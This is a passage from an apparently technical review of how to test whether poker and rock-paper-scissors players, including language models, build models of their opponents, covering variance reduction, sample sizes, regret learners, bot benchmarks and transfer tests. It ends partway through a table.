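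Kingston and colleagues found in this way that their measure of adaptation failed to detect it. The measure compared average winnings in the first thousand hands with those in the second thousand. They tested it on a learner that did have an opponent model, which counted the opponent's visible actions and recomputed its best response every 50 hands. Against a bot that always bets in Kuhn poker, the learner won 0.14 a hand in the first hundred hands and 0.34 after that, but the measure showed an improvement of only 0.04. The learner had done nearly all its learning early in the first thousand hands, so the two averages were similar. In 18 of 20 combinations of game and opponent, the measured change was within 0.04 of zero. So when a language model showed little change on this measure, that was no evidence that it had failed to adapt.

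A learner can also fail because it has too little information. Kingston and colleagues' learner never saw the opponent's card, so it averaged over all the cards the opponent might hold. Against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc, it lost 0.09 a hand in the first hundred hands and 0.26 a hand afterwards, because its reply to this averaged model was easy to beat. Longer matches wouldn't have helped, but revealing more after each hand might. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reveal both players' cards after every hand to speed up learning.

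### Taking out the luck

Poker results depend heavily on the cards and also on the seat. In Murgoci and colleagues' Leduc tests, the equilibrium strategy won 0.61 chips a hand from the maniac when acting second, but only 0.12 when acting first. Each player should therefore play half its hands against each bot in each seat.

In duplicate deals, the dealer records the cards, and the players later play the same deals with their seats and cards swapped, so that both get the same good and bad hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replay each 100-hand sequence this way. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes a smaller version, with 50 games on fixed random seeds and then the same 50 with positions switched. The replay needs a fresh session so that players can't remember the cards from the first run.

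Scripted opponents allow a better use of duplicates, in which the experimenter gives the player under test and each reference player the same cards in the same seat, and gives the bot the same random numbers so that it answers the same bet in the same way. For example, if one bettor never bluffs the station and another bluffs half the time, the difference between their winnings on a hand has a standard deviation of about 3.15 chips with separate deals. With the same deals and the same calls, their winnings differ only when one bluffs and the other doesn't, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.92.

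A third method adjusts the result of each hand for luck. For a bettor who never bluffs the station, a winning card is worth 3.8 chips on average and a losing card nothing, so the average is 1.9. The experimenter subtracts 1.9 from the result whenever the bettor draws a winner and adds 1.9 whenever the bettor draws a loser. These corrections cancel on average, so the mean is still 1.9, but the standard deviation drops from 1.95 to 0.42. The remaining luck comes from the station's calls. The bettor gets 0.2 more than expected when the station calls a winning hand, and 1.8 less when it folds. The experimenter wrote the station's rule, so it is easy to correct for this too, and every hand then scores exactly 1.9. If the bettor does bluff, that hand scores 0.3 whether or not the station calls, so the drop reflects the bad decision.

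*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a general method for poker. It needs an estimate of what each position is worth and the exact strategy of at least one player. The adjusted score is provably right on average whatever the estimates, though bad estimates remove less luck. In no-limit hold'em, the method cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips a hand to about 8, so a match needed only a tenth as many hands. In an earlier match, professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin, but even after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

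The savings are smaller when the experimenter knows only the bot's strategy, as is usual when the player is a person or a language model. When Burch and colleagues tried this in Leduc, with a bot that called or raised at random, the standard deviation fell from 5.76 to 2.98, so a little over a quarter as many hands would give the same precision.

The estimates must be fixed before anyone sees the results, because tuning them afterwards can make the adjusted scores wrong. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrate this with 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals. When they tuned the estimates to make the adjusted scores vary as little as possible, every player appeared to win about 2 big blinds a hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other tunings produced overwhelming statistical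 evidence that a given player had lost, and equally overwhelming evidence that the same player had won. One safeguard is to publish the raw result as well. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), a test of poker agents against a strong program, reports raw winnings beside the adjusted score, with separate corrections for lucky cards and lucky actions.

### How many hands?

Suppose a bettor plays the best response to each opponent from the first hand, and the experimenter wants to show that the average over the pair is above 1.5. Under this play, the standard deviation of a hand's winnings is about 1.95 against the station and 1.0 against the over-folder. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of success, the number of hands against each opponent is

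n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.95² + 1.0²) / (4 × 0.4²) ≈ 59.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 0.4 is the difference between 1.9 and 1.5. The 4 is there because the score is an average of two opponents.

So 118 hands in total are enough only for a bettor who plays perfectly throughout. A bettor who bluffs the station a quarter of the time and the over-folder three-quarters of the time averages 1.7, and showing that this is above 1.5 takes about 305 hands against each opponent.

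The test also needs more hands if the player has to learn first. If the bettor plays at 1.5 for the first fifty hands against each opponent and perfectly after that, the test needs about 154 hands against each. If the experimenter decides in advance to leave out those fifty, it needs only 109. Testing each opponent separately takes about 186 hands against the calling station and 49 against the over-folder.

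Full-sized poker is much noisier. Detecting a gain of 0.4 chips a hand (with blinds of 1 and 2 chips) would take about 33,000 hands at the raw standard deviation that Burch and colleagues report, or a little over 3,000 with their adjusted scores.

These figures treat each hand as independent evidence, which overstates the amount of evidence when the player learns. Someone who misreads the station early may misplay the whole match, and a hundred more hands of the same mistake add little evidence about how often it happens. Experimenters should therefore repeat whole matches and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do this by resampling complete episodes. Even repeated matches can mislead if the player is a language model set to always give its most likely answer. Kingston and colleagues point out that, with this setting, their repeated runs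 differed only in the cards, so the results looked more certain than they were.

### What to look for in the results

Treating both opponents alike at first and then moving in the right direction against each is better evidence of opponent modelling than a high average. In the betting game, bluffing should fall against the station and rise against the over-folder. We can measure this effect, which statisticians call an interaction between opponent and time, as the change in the bluffing rate against the over-folder minus the change against the station. A fixed strategy scores zero on average, and so does a player whose bluffing rises by the same amount against both opponents as the session goes on.

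The first hand is a useful check. If the disguise works and the player's memory is clear, the bluffing rates should be equal before the opponent has acted. A difference at that point means something other than the bot's play revealed its identity.

Decisions are also less noisy than winnings. To detect that a bettor bluffs one opponent 25% of the time and the other 75%, the experimenter needs about 15 losing cards against each, or some 30 hands. Detecting the same behaviour from winnings took 305 hands. In a larger game, the experimenter should examine the decisions where the best responses to the two bots differ, and should list them before the matches begin. The winnings still matter because they show whether the change in play was profitable.

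Irregular play should not count as adaptation. Ganzfried tests whether a player is following a fixed random mix by checking both how often they choose each move and whether their moves are independent from round to round. Of 500 people who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, 195 failed the test for random play with equal odds for each move, and 168 of those failed only on independence. People repeat and alternate moves out of habit, so failing the test does not show that they were responding to the opponent.

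Results should appear as a separate curve over rounds for each opponent, with blocks short enough to catch early learning. Averaging across opponents can hide improvement. In Murgoci and colleagues' Kuhn tests, the program's average winnings from unfamiliar bots hardly seemed to change during training, but its winnings as a share of the maximum possible from each bot rose steadily, because the improvements came against bots from whom there was little to win. That share also includes what a strong default would win, so a fairer scale for a pair of bots puts the best fixed strategy at 0 and the best response to each bot at 1, which gives a bettor who averages 1.7 a score of one half.

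It also helps to decide in advance how to handle incomplete matches. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which uses records of people playing rock-paper-scissors bots, drops games shorter than 50 rounds and fills in missing values as Rock against Rock. Filling in values this way adds Rocks that nobody played, which is harmless if few rounds are missing.

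### Stock advice and helpful prompts

"Don't bluff a calling station" is standard poker advice, and a language model has probably read it many times. Matches against the over-folder will expose a model that follows this advice against everybody. But there is also stock advice for over-folders, so a model may only need to recognise the type of opponent and recall the matching advice. That is still a response to the opponent, though a much easier one than working out the right reply.

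Presenting the game without poker words, as an abstract choice between paying and passing, makes recall less useful. So does giving the bot a weakness that makes the usual advice wrong. Murgoci and colleagues' Leduc set includes a bot that usually bets heavily when it has no pair and plays passively when it has one. A player who treats its big bets as a sign of strength will fold to bluffs.

A prompt can unintentionally give a model information it was meant to work out for itself, such as the opponent's type or a fold rate of 90%. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models playing poker keep written profiles of their opponents, and the software supplies summaries of how those opponents have behaved. This suits a study of how models explain themselves, but a good score under those conditions would not show that a model could gather the information unaided. Doerschuk-Tiberi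 and colleagues instruct models to play an equilibrium style by default and deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. Their prompt contains no facts about the opponent, but it does direct the model to look for them. To find out whether a model adapts unprompted, an experimenter would have to run the same matches without that instruction.

The wording and layout of a prompt can change a model's decisions even when the content stays the same. When Kingston and colleagues reversed the order in which the prompt listed the legal moves, the three models they tested changed between 19% and 27% of their decisions. Giving the models a record of past hands usually made their choices more varied. However, any longer prompt might have had this effect, and they did not test a prompt with the same amount of added text but no history.

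## Can a generic online learner pass without an opponent model?

A generic online learner can pass without an opponent model if each opponent keeps playing the same way. In the betting game, even the reactive rule "bluff if the opponent folded to the last bet" passes against the calling station and the over-folder, although it stores only whether the opponent folded to the last bet.

After a fold, the rule bets every hand until the opponent calls. After a call, it bets only its winning cards, which are half of its hands, until the opponent folds. If the opponent calls each bet with probability c, the rule stops bluffing with probability c per hand and resumes with probability ½(1 − c) per hand. Over a long match, it therefore bluffs with (1 − c)/(1 + c) of its losing cards, and wins 1.86 chips a hand from the station and 1.75 from the over-folder.

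This works well only because the two opponents are so extreme that a single response usually identifies them. Against opponents who call 60% and 40% of bets, the rule averages 1.52 chips a hand, compared with 1.5 for the best fixed strategy and 1.6 for the best response to each opponent. The rule therefore gets less than a fifth of the available gain.

### Learning from regret

Generic online learners use evidence from the whole match. Regret matching is one of the simplest methods. After each round of rock-paper-scissors, the player works out what each move would have scored against the opponent's actual move, and subtracts the average score of the mix that the player used. The player adds the difference to a running total for that move, called its regret. In the next round, the player chooses among the moves with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no move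 has positive regret, the player can choose any move.

Suppose the player starts with equal odds and the opponent plays Rock. The player's mix scores zero on average against Rock, while Paper would have won and Scissors would have lost, so the totals are 0 for Rock, 1 for Paper and −1 for Scissors. The player therefore chooses Paper in the second round. If the opponent keeps playing Rock, Paper's total stays at 1 while the others fall, so the player keeps choosing Paper.

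The totals cannot grow quickly, whatever the opponent does. Let xₐ be move a's total, or zero if the total is negative, and let rₐ be the amount the next round adds to that total. Because the player chooses moves in proportion to xₐ, the sum Σ xₐrₐ is always zero. In each round, the sum of squares Σ xₐ² therefore grows by at most Σ rₐ², which is never more than 5 in rock-paper-scissors. After T rounds, Σ xₐ² is at most 5T, so no total exceeds √(5T). Over 1,000 rounds, the player's mixes score at most 71 points less than the best single move in hindsight.

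Hedge has a tighter limit. Its other name is multiplicative weights, because adding g points to a move's total multiplies that move's weight by e^(ηg). With N moves, a gap of at most D between the best and worst payoffs in a round, and η tuned to the length of the match, its average regret is at most

D √(T ln N / 2).

For 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, that is 47 points.

Low regret means near-best play against a stationary opponent, one that uses the same move probabilities every round. Against such an opponent, one move is a best response in every round, and the best single move in hindsight scores at least as much as that move. For example, if a bot plays 20% Rock, 20% Paper and 60% Scissors, always playing Rock earns 400 points on average over 1,000 rounds, so Hedge must earn at least 353.

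The same reasoning applies to the betting game. Suppose that the bettor learns after every hand whether the opponent would have called a bet. In 2,000 hands, the bettor gets about 1,000 losing cards, and using Hedge to choose between bluffing and checking with them wins at most 37 fewer chips than the better of always bluffing and always checking. The bettor therefore averages at least 1.88 chips a hand against either the station or the over-folder. No fixed strategy can average more than 1.5 across the two opponents.

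### What the player cannot see

In real games, the bettor rarely gets that information. A player who checks does not find out whether a bluff would have worked. Bandit algorithms learn only from the payoffs of the moves they make. Exp3, a bandit version of Hedge, divides each payoff by the probability of choosing the move that earned it. If a player bluffs 10% of the time and a bluff earns 2 chips, Exp3 adds 20 to bluffing's total, which makes up for the nine times in ten, on average, when the player doesn't bluff and Exp3 adds nothing. The totals are right on average, but they vary much more than Hedge's.

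Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a regret limit for Exp3 of √(7Tk ln k), where T is the number of rounds, k is the number of moves and payoffs differ by at most 1. Bluffing earns between −2 and 2 chips, a range of 4, so the limit here is four times as large, or 394 chips over 1,000 losing cards. The missing information therefore lowers the guaranteed average against each opponent from 1.88 to 1.70, which is still enough to pass.

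The bettor can learn most of what a bluff would reveal by betting with winning cards, because the opponent cannot see the card and responds exactly as it would to a bluff. Bard uses a general version of this method, called imaginary observations, in full-sized poker. After each hand, the program calculates what it would have earned with other cards if the opponent had made the same bets. When the opponent's cards stay hidden, this introduces a small error, because two players cannot hold the same card.

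The player still has to bet sometimes, because a player who checked with every card would never learn anything about when the opponent calls. Bard mentions a poker program that began by playing an approximate equilibrium strategy while it observed its opponent. It could do badly because equilibrium play left parts of the opponent's behaviour unexplored.

### Opponents that react

Low regret means much less against a bot that follows a pattern. For example, a learner can break even against the bot that repeats Rock, Paper, Scissors in order and still have no regret, because playing the same move every round would also average zero.

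Bots that react to the player are a bigger problem. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 104. No single move repeated every round would have scored more against the moves that tit-for-tat made, so this player has zero regret. But always cooperating would have earned 300, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated too. Hedge also learns to defect, since defecting scores more than cooperating against either move.

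Arora and colleagues point out that ordinary regret compares the player with an impossible rival, who secretly makes different moves while the opponent goes on reacting to the original ones. They propose policy regret instead, which lets the opponent react to the alternative. If uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) is the payoff in round t after the player has made moves x₁ to xₜ, then policy regret is

maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

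The player who always defects has a policy regret of 300 − 104 = 196. The player who always cooperates has a policy regret of zero but an ordinary regret of 200, because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have scored 500. The two measures rank these players in opposite orders. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

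No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that punishes one first move for the rest of the match. A player who makes that move cannot escape the punishment, but their ordinary regret is zero because every later move is equally bad.

However, a learner can cope with an opponent that remembers only a limited number of rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each move for a block of rounds and then learn from the block's average payoff. With blocks of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a block of cooperation averages at least 2.7 points a round and a block of defection at most 1.4, so the learner moves towards cooperation. Learning is slower, though, because if an algorithm's ordinary regret grows in proportion to √T, the block version's policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3).

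This guarantee does not cover bots that remember the whole match. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses records of 21 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against such a bot. The bot counts how often the player repeats their previous move, switches to the move that beats it, or switches to the move it beats. It predicts that the player will do the most common of the three and plays the counter. The more a player relies on a successful habit, the easier they are for the bot to predict. A player who knew the bot's rule could keep the same counts, work out its next move and beat it, except when ties in the counts made the bot choose at random.

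### The rock-paper-scissors benchmark

A benchmark built from old tournament programs shows how well generic learners do against a mixture of simple and adaptive bots. The programs come from two programming tournaments for repeated rock-paper-scissors that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) collects 43 of them, including deliberately weak ones that the organisers had added. Matches last 1,000 rounds, and a player's score is its wins minus its losses. The paper reports the average score against all 43 bots and the largest average loss to any one of them, which is a rough measure of exploitability.

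The bots include the 20–20–60 bot described above, one that always plays Rock, one that repeats the three moves in order, and copybot, which plays whatever beats the opponent's last move. Others count moves, look for patterns or switch between several methods. Always playing Rock averages −610 because the adaptive bots exploit it heavily, and always playing Paper or always playing Scissors does no better. Playing each move a third of the time averages zero.

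| Player | Average score per match | Heaviest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regret learners with no context | 48 to 67 | 22 to 35 |
| Regret learners using the last round | 165 to 178 | 48 to 91 |
| Regret learners using the last two rounds | 171 to 175 | 100 to 155 |
| Regret learners choosing among six suggestions | 157 to 165 | 16 to 24 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201 | 46 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
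| PopRL, a reinforcement learner | 258 | 11 |
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |

Each range covers four algorithms, including regret matching. Without context, they look for the best single move and so fail to exploit bots that follow patterns. With the last round as context, each algorithm runs as nine separate learners, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. One learner might learn, for example, that Rock does well after both players have played Paper. Adding this context roughly triples the average score without any explicit prediction of the opponent's next move.

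Adding a second round of context hardly raises the score, but it makes the learners easier to exploit. It increases the number of learners to 81, so each learns from only about 12 of the 1,000 rounds on average.

The six suggestions are a more efficient way to use the last round. They are the opponent's last move, the player's own last move, and the moves that beat or lose to each of those. A single learner chooses among the suggestions instead of among Rock, Paper and Scissors. Against copybot, for example, the right suggestion is always the move that loses to the player's own last move. If the player last played Paper, copybot will play Scissors, so Rock wins.

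### How Iocaine Powder works

Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first tournament, and Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second. Both programs explicitly predict the opponent's next move.

Iocaine Powder predicts in several ways, including counting the opponent's moves and searching for repeated sequences. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* gives an example in which the last six moves are Rock, Paper, Scissors, Rock, Paper, Rock. The same sequence occurred earlier in the match and Scissors came next, so the program guesses Scissors. It searches six lengths of history this way and also includes random guessing.

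It then turns each prediction method into six strategies. If the method predicts Rock, the first strategy plays Paper. An opponent who foresees that will play Scissors, so the second strategy plays Rock. An opponent who foresees that too will play Paper, so the third strategy plays Scissors. One more step leads back to Paper. The other three strategies assume that the opponent is using the same method to predict Iocaine Powder, and apply the same reasoning from the opponent's side.

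In every round, Iocaine Powder plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. This final step resembles a generic online learner because it selects strategies only by their past success. The program therefore has much the same structure as the learner with six suggestions, but its suggestions come from much better predictions. Greenberg adds more predictors and more advanced history matching to this design.

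Other programs rely more on the opponent model. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) describes a player that uses several possible models of its opponent, each of which can include the opponent's model of the player. The player outperformed the top programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition without being given their strategies in advance.

### Learners that name or predict the opponent

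Lanctot and colleagues also trained a neural network by reinforcement learning against the bots. It averaged about 220 points a match when tested against the same bots it had trained against, but only 120 to 130 when it trained against 33 of them and was tested against the other ten. Adding a second training task, identifying the current opponent, raised its score against unfamiliar bots by about 11 to 16 points a match. The network had not been trained to identify those bots, so the benefit must have come from getting better at detecting differences in play.

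PopRL combines the naming task with training against both the bots and another copy of itself. It scored 258 points, slightly more than Iocaine Powder, but it had trained against all 43 bots in the test. Iocaine Powder was written without access to the other competitors' entries, so comparing the two scores is not a fair test of how well each program works out an unfamiliar opponent.

Chinchilla had no training in the game. Lanctot and colleagues gave it the match history and played the counter to the opponent's most likely next move according to the model. Two-thirds of its total score came from six of the 43 bots. It scored at least 84% of the maximum against each of the six, including 1,000 points out of 1,000 against the bot that repeats the three moves in order. It lost to both tournament winners. Against the 20–20–60 bot it scored 344, slightly less than Hedge's guaranteed minimum of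 353.

Newer entries also score below the two winners. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the predict-and-counter method with a newer language model, Gemma 3, and scored 193 points. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write complete programs for the game. The most balanced version of this method averaged 160, and the best single program scored 238.

That program's design closely resembles Iocaine Powder's. Its 32 predictors vote on the opponent's next move. The program weights each vote by the fifth power of the predictor's recent success, so a predictor with twice the score of another gets 32 times the weight. One predictor, described in the code as "Theory of Mind", guesses how the opponent is predicting the program. We cannot tell from the overall score how much this predictor contributed.

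### Choosing among prepared poker strategies

Full-sized poker has far too many situations to run a separate learner for each. Bard's implicit modelling instead has a learner choose among a few complete strategies prepared before the match. *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) calls this collection a portfolio.

To build it, they used records of programs that had played in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. For each program, they produced an imitation and a counter-strategy designed to limit losses if the opponent played differently from the records. They then chose four counter-strategies that together did well against the imitations. During a match, the finished program uses imaginary observations to estimate what each of the four would have earned. A bandit version of Hedge turns these estimates into weights, and the program plays the weighted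 mixture.

Against imitations of the four programs that these strategies were designed to beat, the learner won 732.5 thousandths of a big blind a hand, and an equilibrium strategy won 368.7. Bard also tested a fixed counter-strategy built from the combined records of the same four opponents, which won 682.6. A fixed strategy can therefore provide about 86% of the learner's improvement over equilibrium play. The learner's lead of 50 thousandths over the fixed strategy is clearly larger than the margin of error, and it is a better measure of what adapting added than the lead over equilibrium play.

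A larger portfolio with counter-strategies to more programs won only 660. It contained the same four strategies, but the learner needed extra hands to find out that the others were worse.

The four-strategy version also worked against opponents it had not prepared for. In matches against the 2011 entrants, it won 317 thousandths a hand and the next best program won 277, so it would have taken first place. A similar learner entered the 2012 competition and came fourth, winning 7 thousandths a hand while the leader won 29. Many of the 2012 entrants used or imitated approximate equilibrium strategies, and Bard suggests there may have been little left to exploit.

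Hennes and colleagues took the explicit approach in Leduc hold'em, where Gemini also wrote programs for 100-hand matches. Two of the test opponents were AlwaysCall, which never folds or raises, and AlwaysFold, which folds to any raise. The strongest version of the method produced a mixture of programs that won 110 chips a match from AlwaysCall, compared with 62 for equilibrium play, and 42 from AlwaysFold, compared with 57 for equilibrium play.

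One fixed strategy does well against both opponents, even though they look like a counterbalanced pair. It raises every hand in the first round, and if the opponent calls, it plays the second round as it would against a calling station. AlwaysFold gives up its 1-chip ante every hand, for a total of 100 chips. AlwaysCall loses 120, because raising with jacks loses little compared with what the strategy wins later. The average of 110 is the most any fixed strategy can earn against the pair, far above the mixture's 76. But the mixture also had to hold up against an equilibrium opponent, and a strategy that always raises would do that less well.

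The best single program did pass the test. Its published scores imply an average of about 121 chips against AlwaysCall and AlwaysFold, compared with 123 for the best response to each. The program has a conventional opponent model, which counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in each situation. It uses these counts to estimate the value of each possible action.

### Are payoff totals a model of the opponent?

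There is a good argument that a generic learner's payoff totals are an opponent model. In the betting game, a bluff earns 2 − 4c chips on average, where c is the probability that the opponent calls, so a learner that has found bluffing to be worth −1.6 has in effect recorded that the opponent calls 90% of the time. In rock-paper-scissors against the 20–20–60 bot, Rock averages 0.4, Paper −0.4 and Scissors 0, and only one set of move frequencies gives those averages. Anyone who could read Hedge's totals could therefore work out how often the bot had played each move. Bard similarly describes the estimated payoffs of a portfolio as a compressed representation of the opponent's strategy.

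The argument against counting the learner's totals as an opponent model is that the learner never uses them to predict anything. They record only how well each of its own options has done. In a large game, they also leave out most of the opponent's behaviour. Four payoff estimates cannot determine what a poker player will do in thousands of situations, and two opponents who play quite differently could produce the same four estimates.

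The second view fits the usual meaning of a predictive model better. By that standard, Iocaine Powder has opponent models because its strategies start from predictions of a player's next move. Hedge has none, even when it wins just as much. The difference may never affect the score against a stationary opponent in an unchanging game. It does matter if, for instance, the payoffs change and the opponent keeps the same habits, because Hedge's totals are then out of date while the predictions still hold.

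## Which further tests separate an opponent model from a generic learner?

After a long match against an unchanging opponent, a generic learner and a player with an opponent model may make exactly the same bets, even though the first has stored payoffs and the second has stored predictions about the opponent. To tell them apart, an experimenter can wait until the player has learned, then change the situation, the payoffs or the whole game, or remove the opponent and bring it back later. The experimenter then looks at the player's next decision, before any new results come in.

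### A new situation

In the betting game, suppose the dealer gives the bettor only winning cards at the start of each match. The bettor bets on all of them and sees how often the opponent calls. Then the dealer gives the bettor a losing card, which is the first chance to bluff.

A bettor who has counted the opponent's calls over five winning cards can usually tell whether to bluff, because in 99% of matches the calling station calls at least three of the five bets and the over-folder folds to at least three. A learner that keeps separate totals for winning and losing cards has no information about bluffing at that point, so it is equally likely to bluff either opponent.

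Each match provides only one first bluffing decision, but the experimenter does not need many matches. Suppose a player bluffs the over-folder in all five of their matches and the calling station in none of five. If the five bluffs were spread at random over the ten matches, the chance of that split would be 1 in 252.

A learner that pools results across all its cards does worse than one that keeps them separate. With winning cards, betting earns 1.8 chips a hand more than checking against the station, which calls the bets, but only 0.2 more against the over-folder. The first learner would therefore be more likely to bluff the station than to bluff the over-folder.

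The reactive rule "bluff if the opponent folded to the last bet" also passes the test, because it can use the opponent's responses to bets made with winning cards. It bluffs 90% of the time against the over-folder and 10% against the station. The experimenter can rule it out by looking at matches in which the opponent's last response was unusual for that opponent. Suppose the station has called 17 of 20 bets but folded to the last one. The bettor who counts calls values a bluff at 2 − 4 × 0.85 = −1.4 chips and checks, while the reactive rule bluffs.

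Regret learners with imaginary observations also pass, because they count each called bet as a bluff that would have lost 2 chips. Changing the payoffs is a better test for this kind of learner.

### New payoffs

Suppose there are two over-folders, one who calls 10% of bets and one who calls 40%. A bluff earns 1.6 chips on average against the first and 0.4 against the second, so the bettor should always bluff both. Once the bettor has learned this, the experimenter privately announces a charge of 1 chip on every pot that the bettor wins by a fold. A successful bluff now earns 1 chip instead of 2, so a bluff against an opponent who calls a fraction c of bets is worth (1 − c) − 2c, or 1 − 3c, on average.

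| | Opponent calls 10% | Opponent calls 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a bluff at first | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| With a charge of 1 on pots won by a fold | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Old value minus 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| With a fine of 4 on called bluffs | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Old value minus 4 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

A bettor with an estimate of each calling rate can work out the new values and stop bluffing the second opponent immediately, while a learner that relies on its past payoffs keeps bluffing both. If Hedge was dealt 100 losing cards against the second opponent before the announcement, bluffing is about 40 chips ahead of checking. That lead then shrinks by 0.2 chips per losing card, so bluffing stays ahead for another 200 losing cards. The experimenter should use the first decisions after the announcement and hide the results of those hands so the player can't learn from them.

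However, a learner can get both decisions right by subtracting the charge from the values it has learned, even though this gets the amounts slightly wrong because the charge applies only when the opponent folds. The experimenter can detect this by replacing the charge with a fine of 4 chips on every bluff that the opponent calls. The first opponent calls so rarely that bluffing is still profitable, but subtracting 4 from the old values makes bluffing look unprofitable against both. A learner that ignores the fine will bluff both opponents, one that subtracts it will bluff neither, and a bettor who knows the calling rates will bluff only the first.

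Each payoff rule tests whether the player treats the calling rate as above or below a certain level. Bluffing is profitable if the opponent calls less than half the time under the original rules, less than a third of the time with the charge, and less than a quarter of the time with the fine. A player who responds correctly to many such rules without practice must have something equivalent to the calling rate, and therefore has an opponent model for this one decision.

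The design comes from research on animal learning. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early experiment in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenters then made the reward unpleasant by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, and put the animals back at the lever without giving any more rewards. Moderately trained animals pressed less, but those trained long after they had learned the task kept pressing. Researchers treat this persistence as the mark of a habit.

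*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a gentler version. Mice earned one flavour of liquid food by pressing, and were tested once after filling up on that flavour and once after filling up on a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had worked for. Since they were full both times, a general loss of appetite would not explain the difference.

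*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains why the first choice after the change is so informative. A learner that stores only the long-run value of each action has to experience the new outcome before it can correct that value, however fast it learns, while one that stores where each action leads, and separately what each outcome is worth, can recalculate immediately.

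They also describe a learner that falls between these two. It stores how often each starting point eventually leads to each later situation, but not the individual steps. It can adjust immediately when the outcomes change in value, but not when a path is blocked. In poker, this learner might store that betting in both rounds made an opponent fold by the end of the hand 84% of the time. It could adjust to a new charge on folds. But if the rules changed to allow only one round of betting, it could not predict how often the opponent would fold, whereas a bettor who knew that the opponent called each bet 40% of the time would expect folds 60% of the time. Changing the rules as well as the payoffs would therefore separate the two players.

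The animal results also suggest caution about long matches. A person who started with a good model of the opponent might be betting out of habit by the five-hundredth hand, and would then fail the test. Testing some players early and others late would show whether this happens.

### The return of a known opponent

The reactive rule that passed the first test fails if the opponent leaves and comes back. Suppose the bettor plays 100 hands against the station, then 200 against the over-folder, and then meets the station again. Each opponent keeps a neutral name throughout, and the bettor's first card after the station returns is a losing one. The most recent response came from the over-folder and was probably a fold, so the reactive rule bluffs, while a player who remembers the station does not.

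Hedge with a single set of totals also fails, because bluffing gained more from the over-folder than it lost to the station. Bluffing is therefore about 80 chips ahead when the station returns, and it takes another 50 losing cards to erase that lead. Hedge would similarly be slow to go back to Paper if the Rock-then-Scissors bot returned to Rock.

But a learner that keeps separate totals for each name passes, because it goes back to its old totals. The experimenter can rule this learner out by changing the payoffs while the opponent is away. If the over-folder who calls 40% of bets returns after the charge on folds is announced, the learner's old totals still favour bluffing, but a player who remembers the calling rate will check.

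If the opponents have no names, the player has to recognise them by how they play. The station and the over-folder are too easy to use here, because even a player who has never met them can choose the right reply after one or two responses. The test needs an opponent that takes many moves to learn but few to recognise. For example, a rock-paper-scissors bot might repeat a random sequence of ten moves. On the first meeting, nobody can predict the whole sequence until the bot has played it once. On the second, two or three moves will often show where the bot is in the sequence, and a player who remembers it can win from then on. A player who only counts recent moves takes as long as on the first meeting.

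Comparing the returning bot with a new bot that plays a different ten-move sequence at the same stage of the session helps an experimenter avoid mistaking general practice for memory of the opponent. Iocaine Powder would probably pass even this test because it searches for repeated sequences, even though it has no record of having met two different opponents.

### The same opponent in a new game

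A player who understands how an opponent thinks should be able to use that knowledge in a different game. Work first presented as *Transfer of learned opponent models in repeated games* tested this by having people play against computer opponents that reasoned to a limited depth. A level-1 bot expected the player to repeat their last move, and played the move that beats it. A level-2 bot expected the player to play the move that beats the bot's last move, and countered that. Both bots played at random in 10% of rounds.

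In the first experiment, 52 people each played three games of 50 rounds. Each person faced the same bot in all three games, either level 1 or level 2. The first game was rock-paper-scissors. The second, Fire-Water-Grass, has the same rules with different names. Water beats fire, fire beats grass and grass beats water. In the third, both players choose a number from 1 to 5, and a player wins by choosing exactly one more than the other, with 1 beating 5.

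People averaged 0.29 points a round in rock-paper-scissors, 0.45 in Fire-Water-Grass and 0.31 in the numbers game. A player who knew the bot's rule would average 0.9. The researchers measured what people carried over between games by looking at rounds 2 to 6 of each, when people had had little time to learn the new game.

In the second experiment, another 50 people played every game against both bots, with 20 rounds against one, 20 against the other, and then 10 more against each. The researchers balanced which bot came first. The third game was now a penalty shootout, in which the player shoots left, right or centre and scores if the goalkeeper goes elsewhere. A random shooter scores two times in three, so the researchers adjusted the scores to make random play average zero. Over all rounds, people averaged 0.20, 0.28 and 0.35 in the three games.

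| Average score in rounds 2 to 6 | Rock-paper-scissors | Fire-Water-Grass | Third game |
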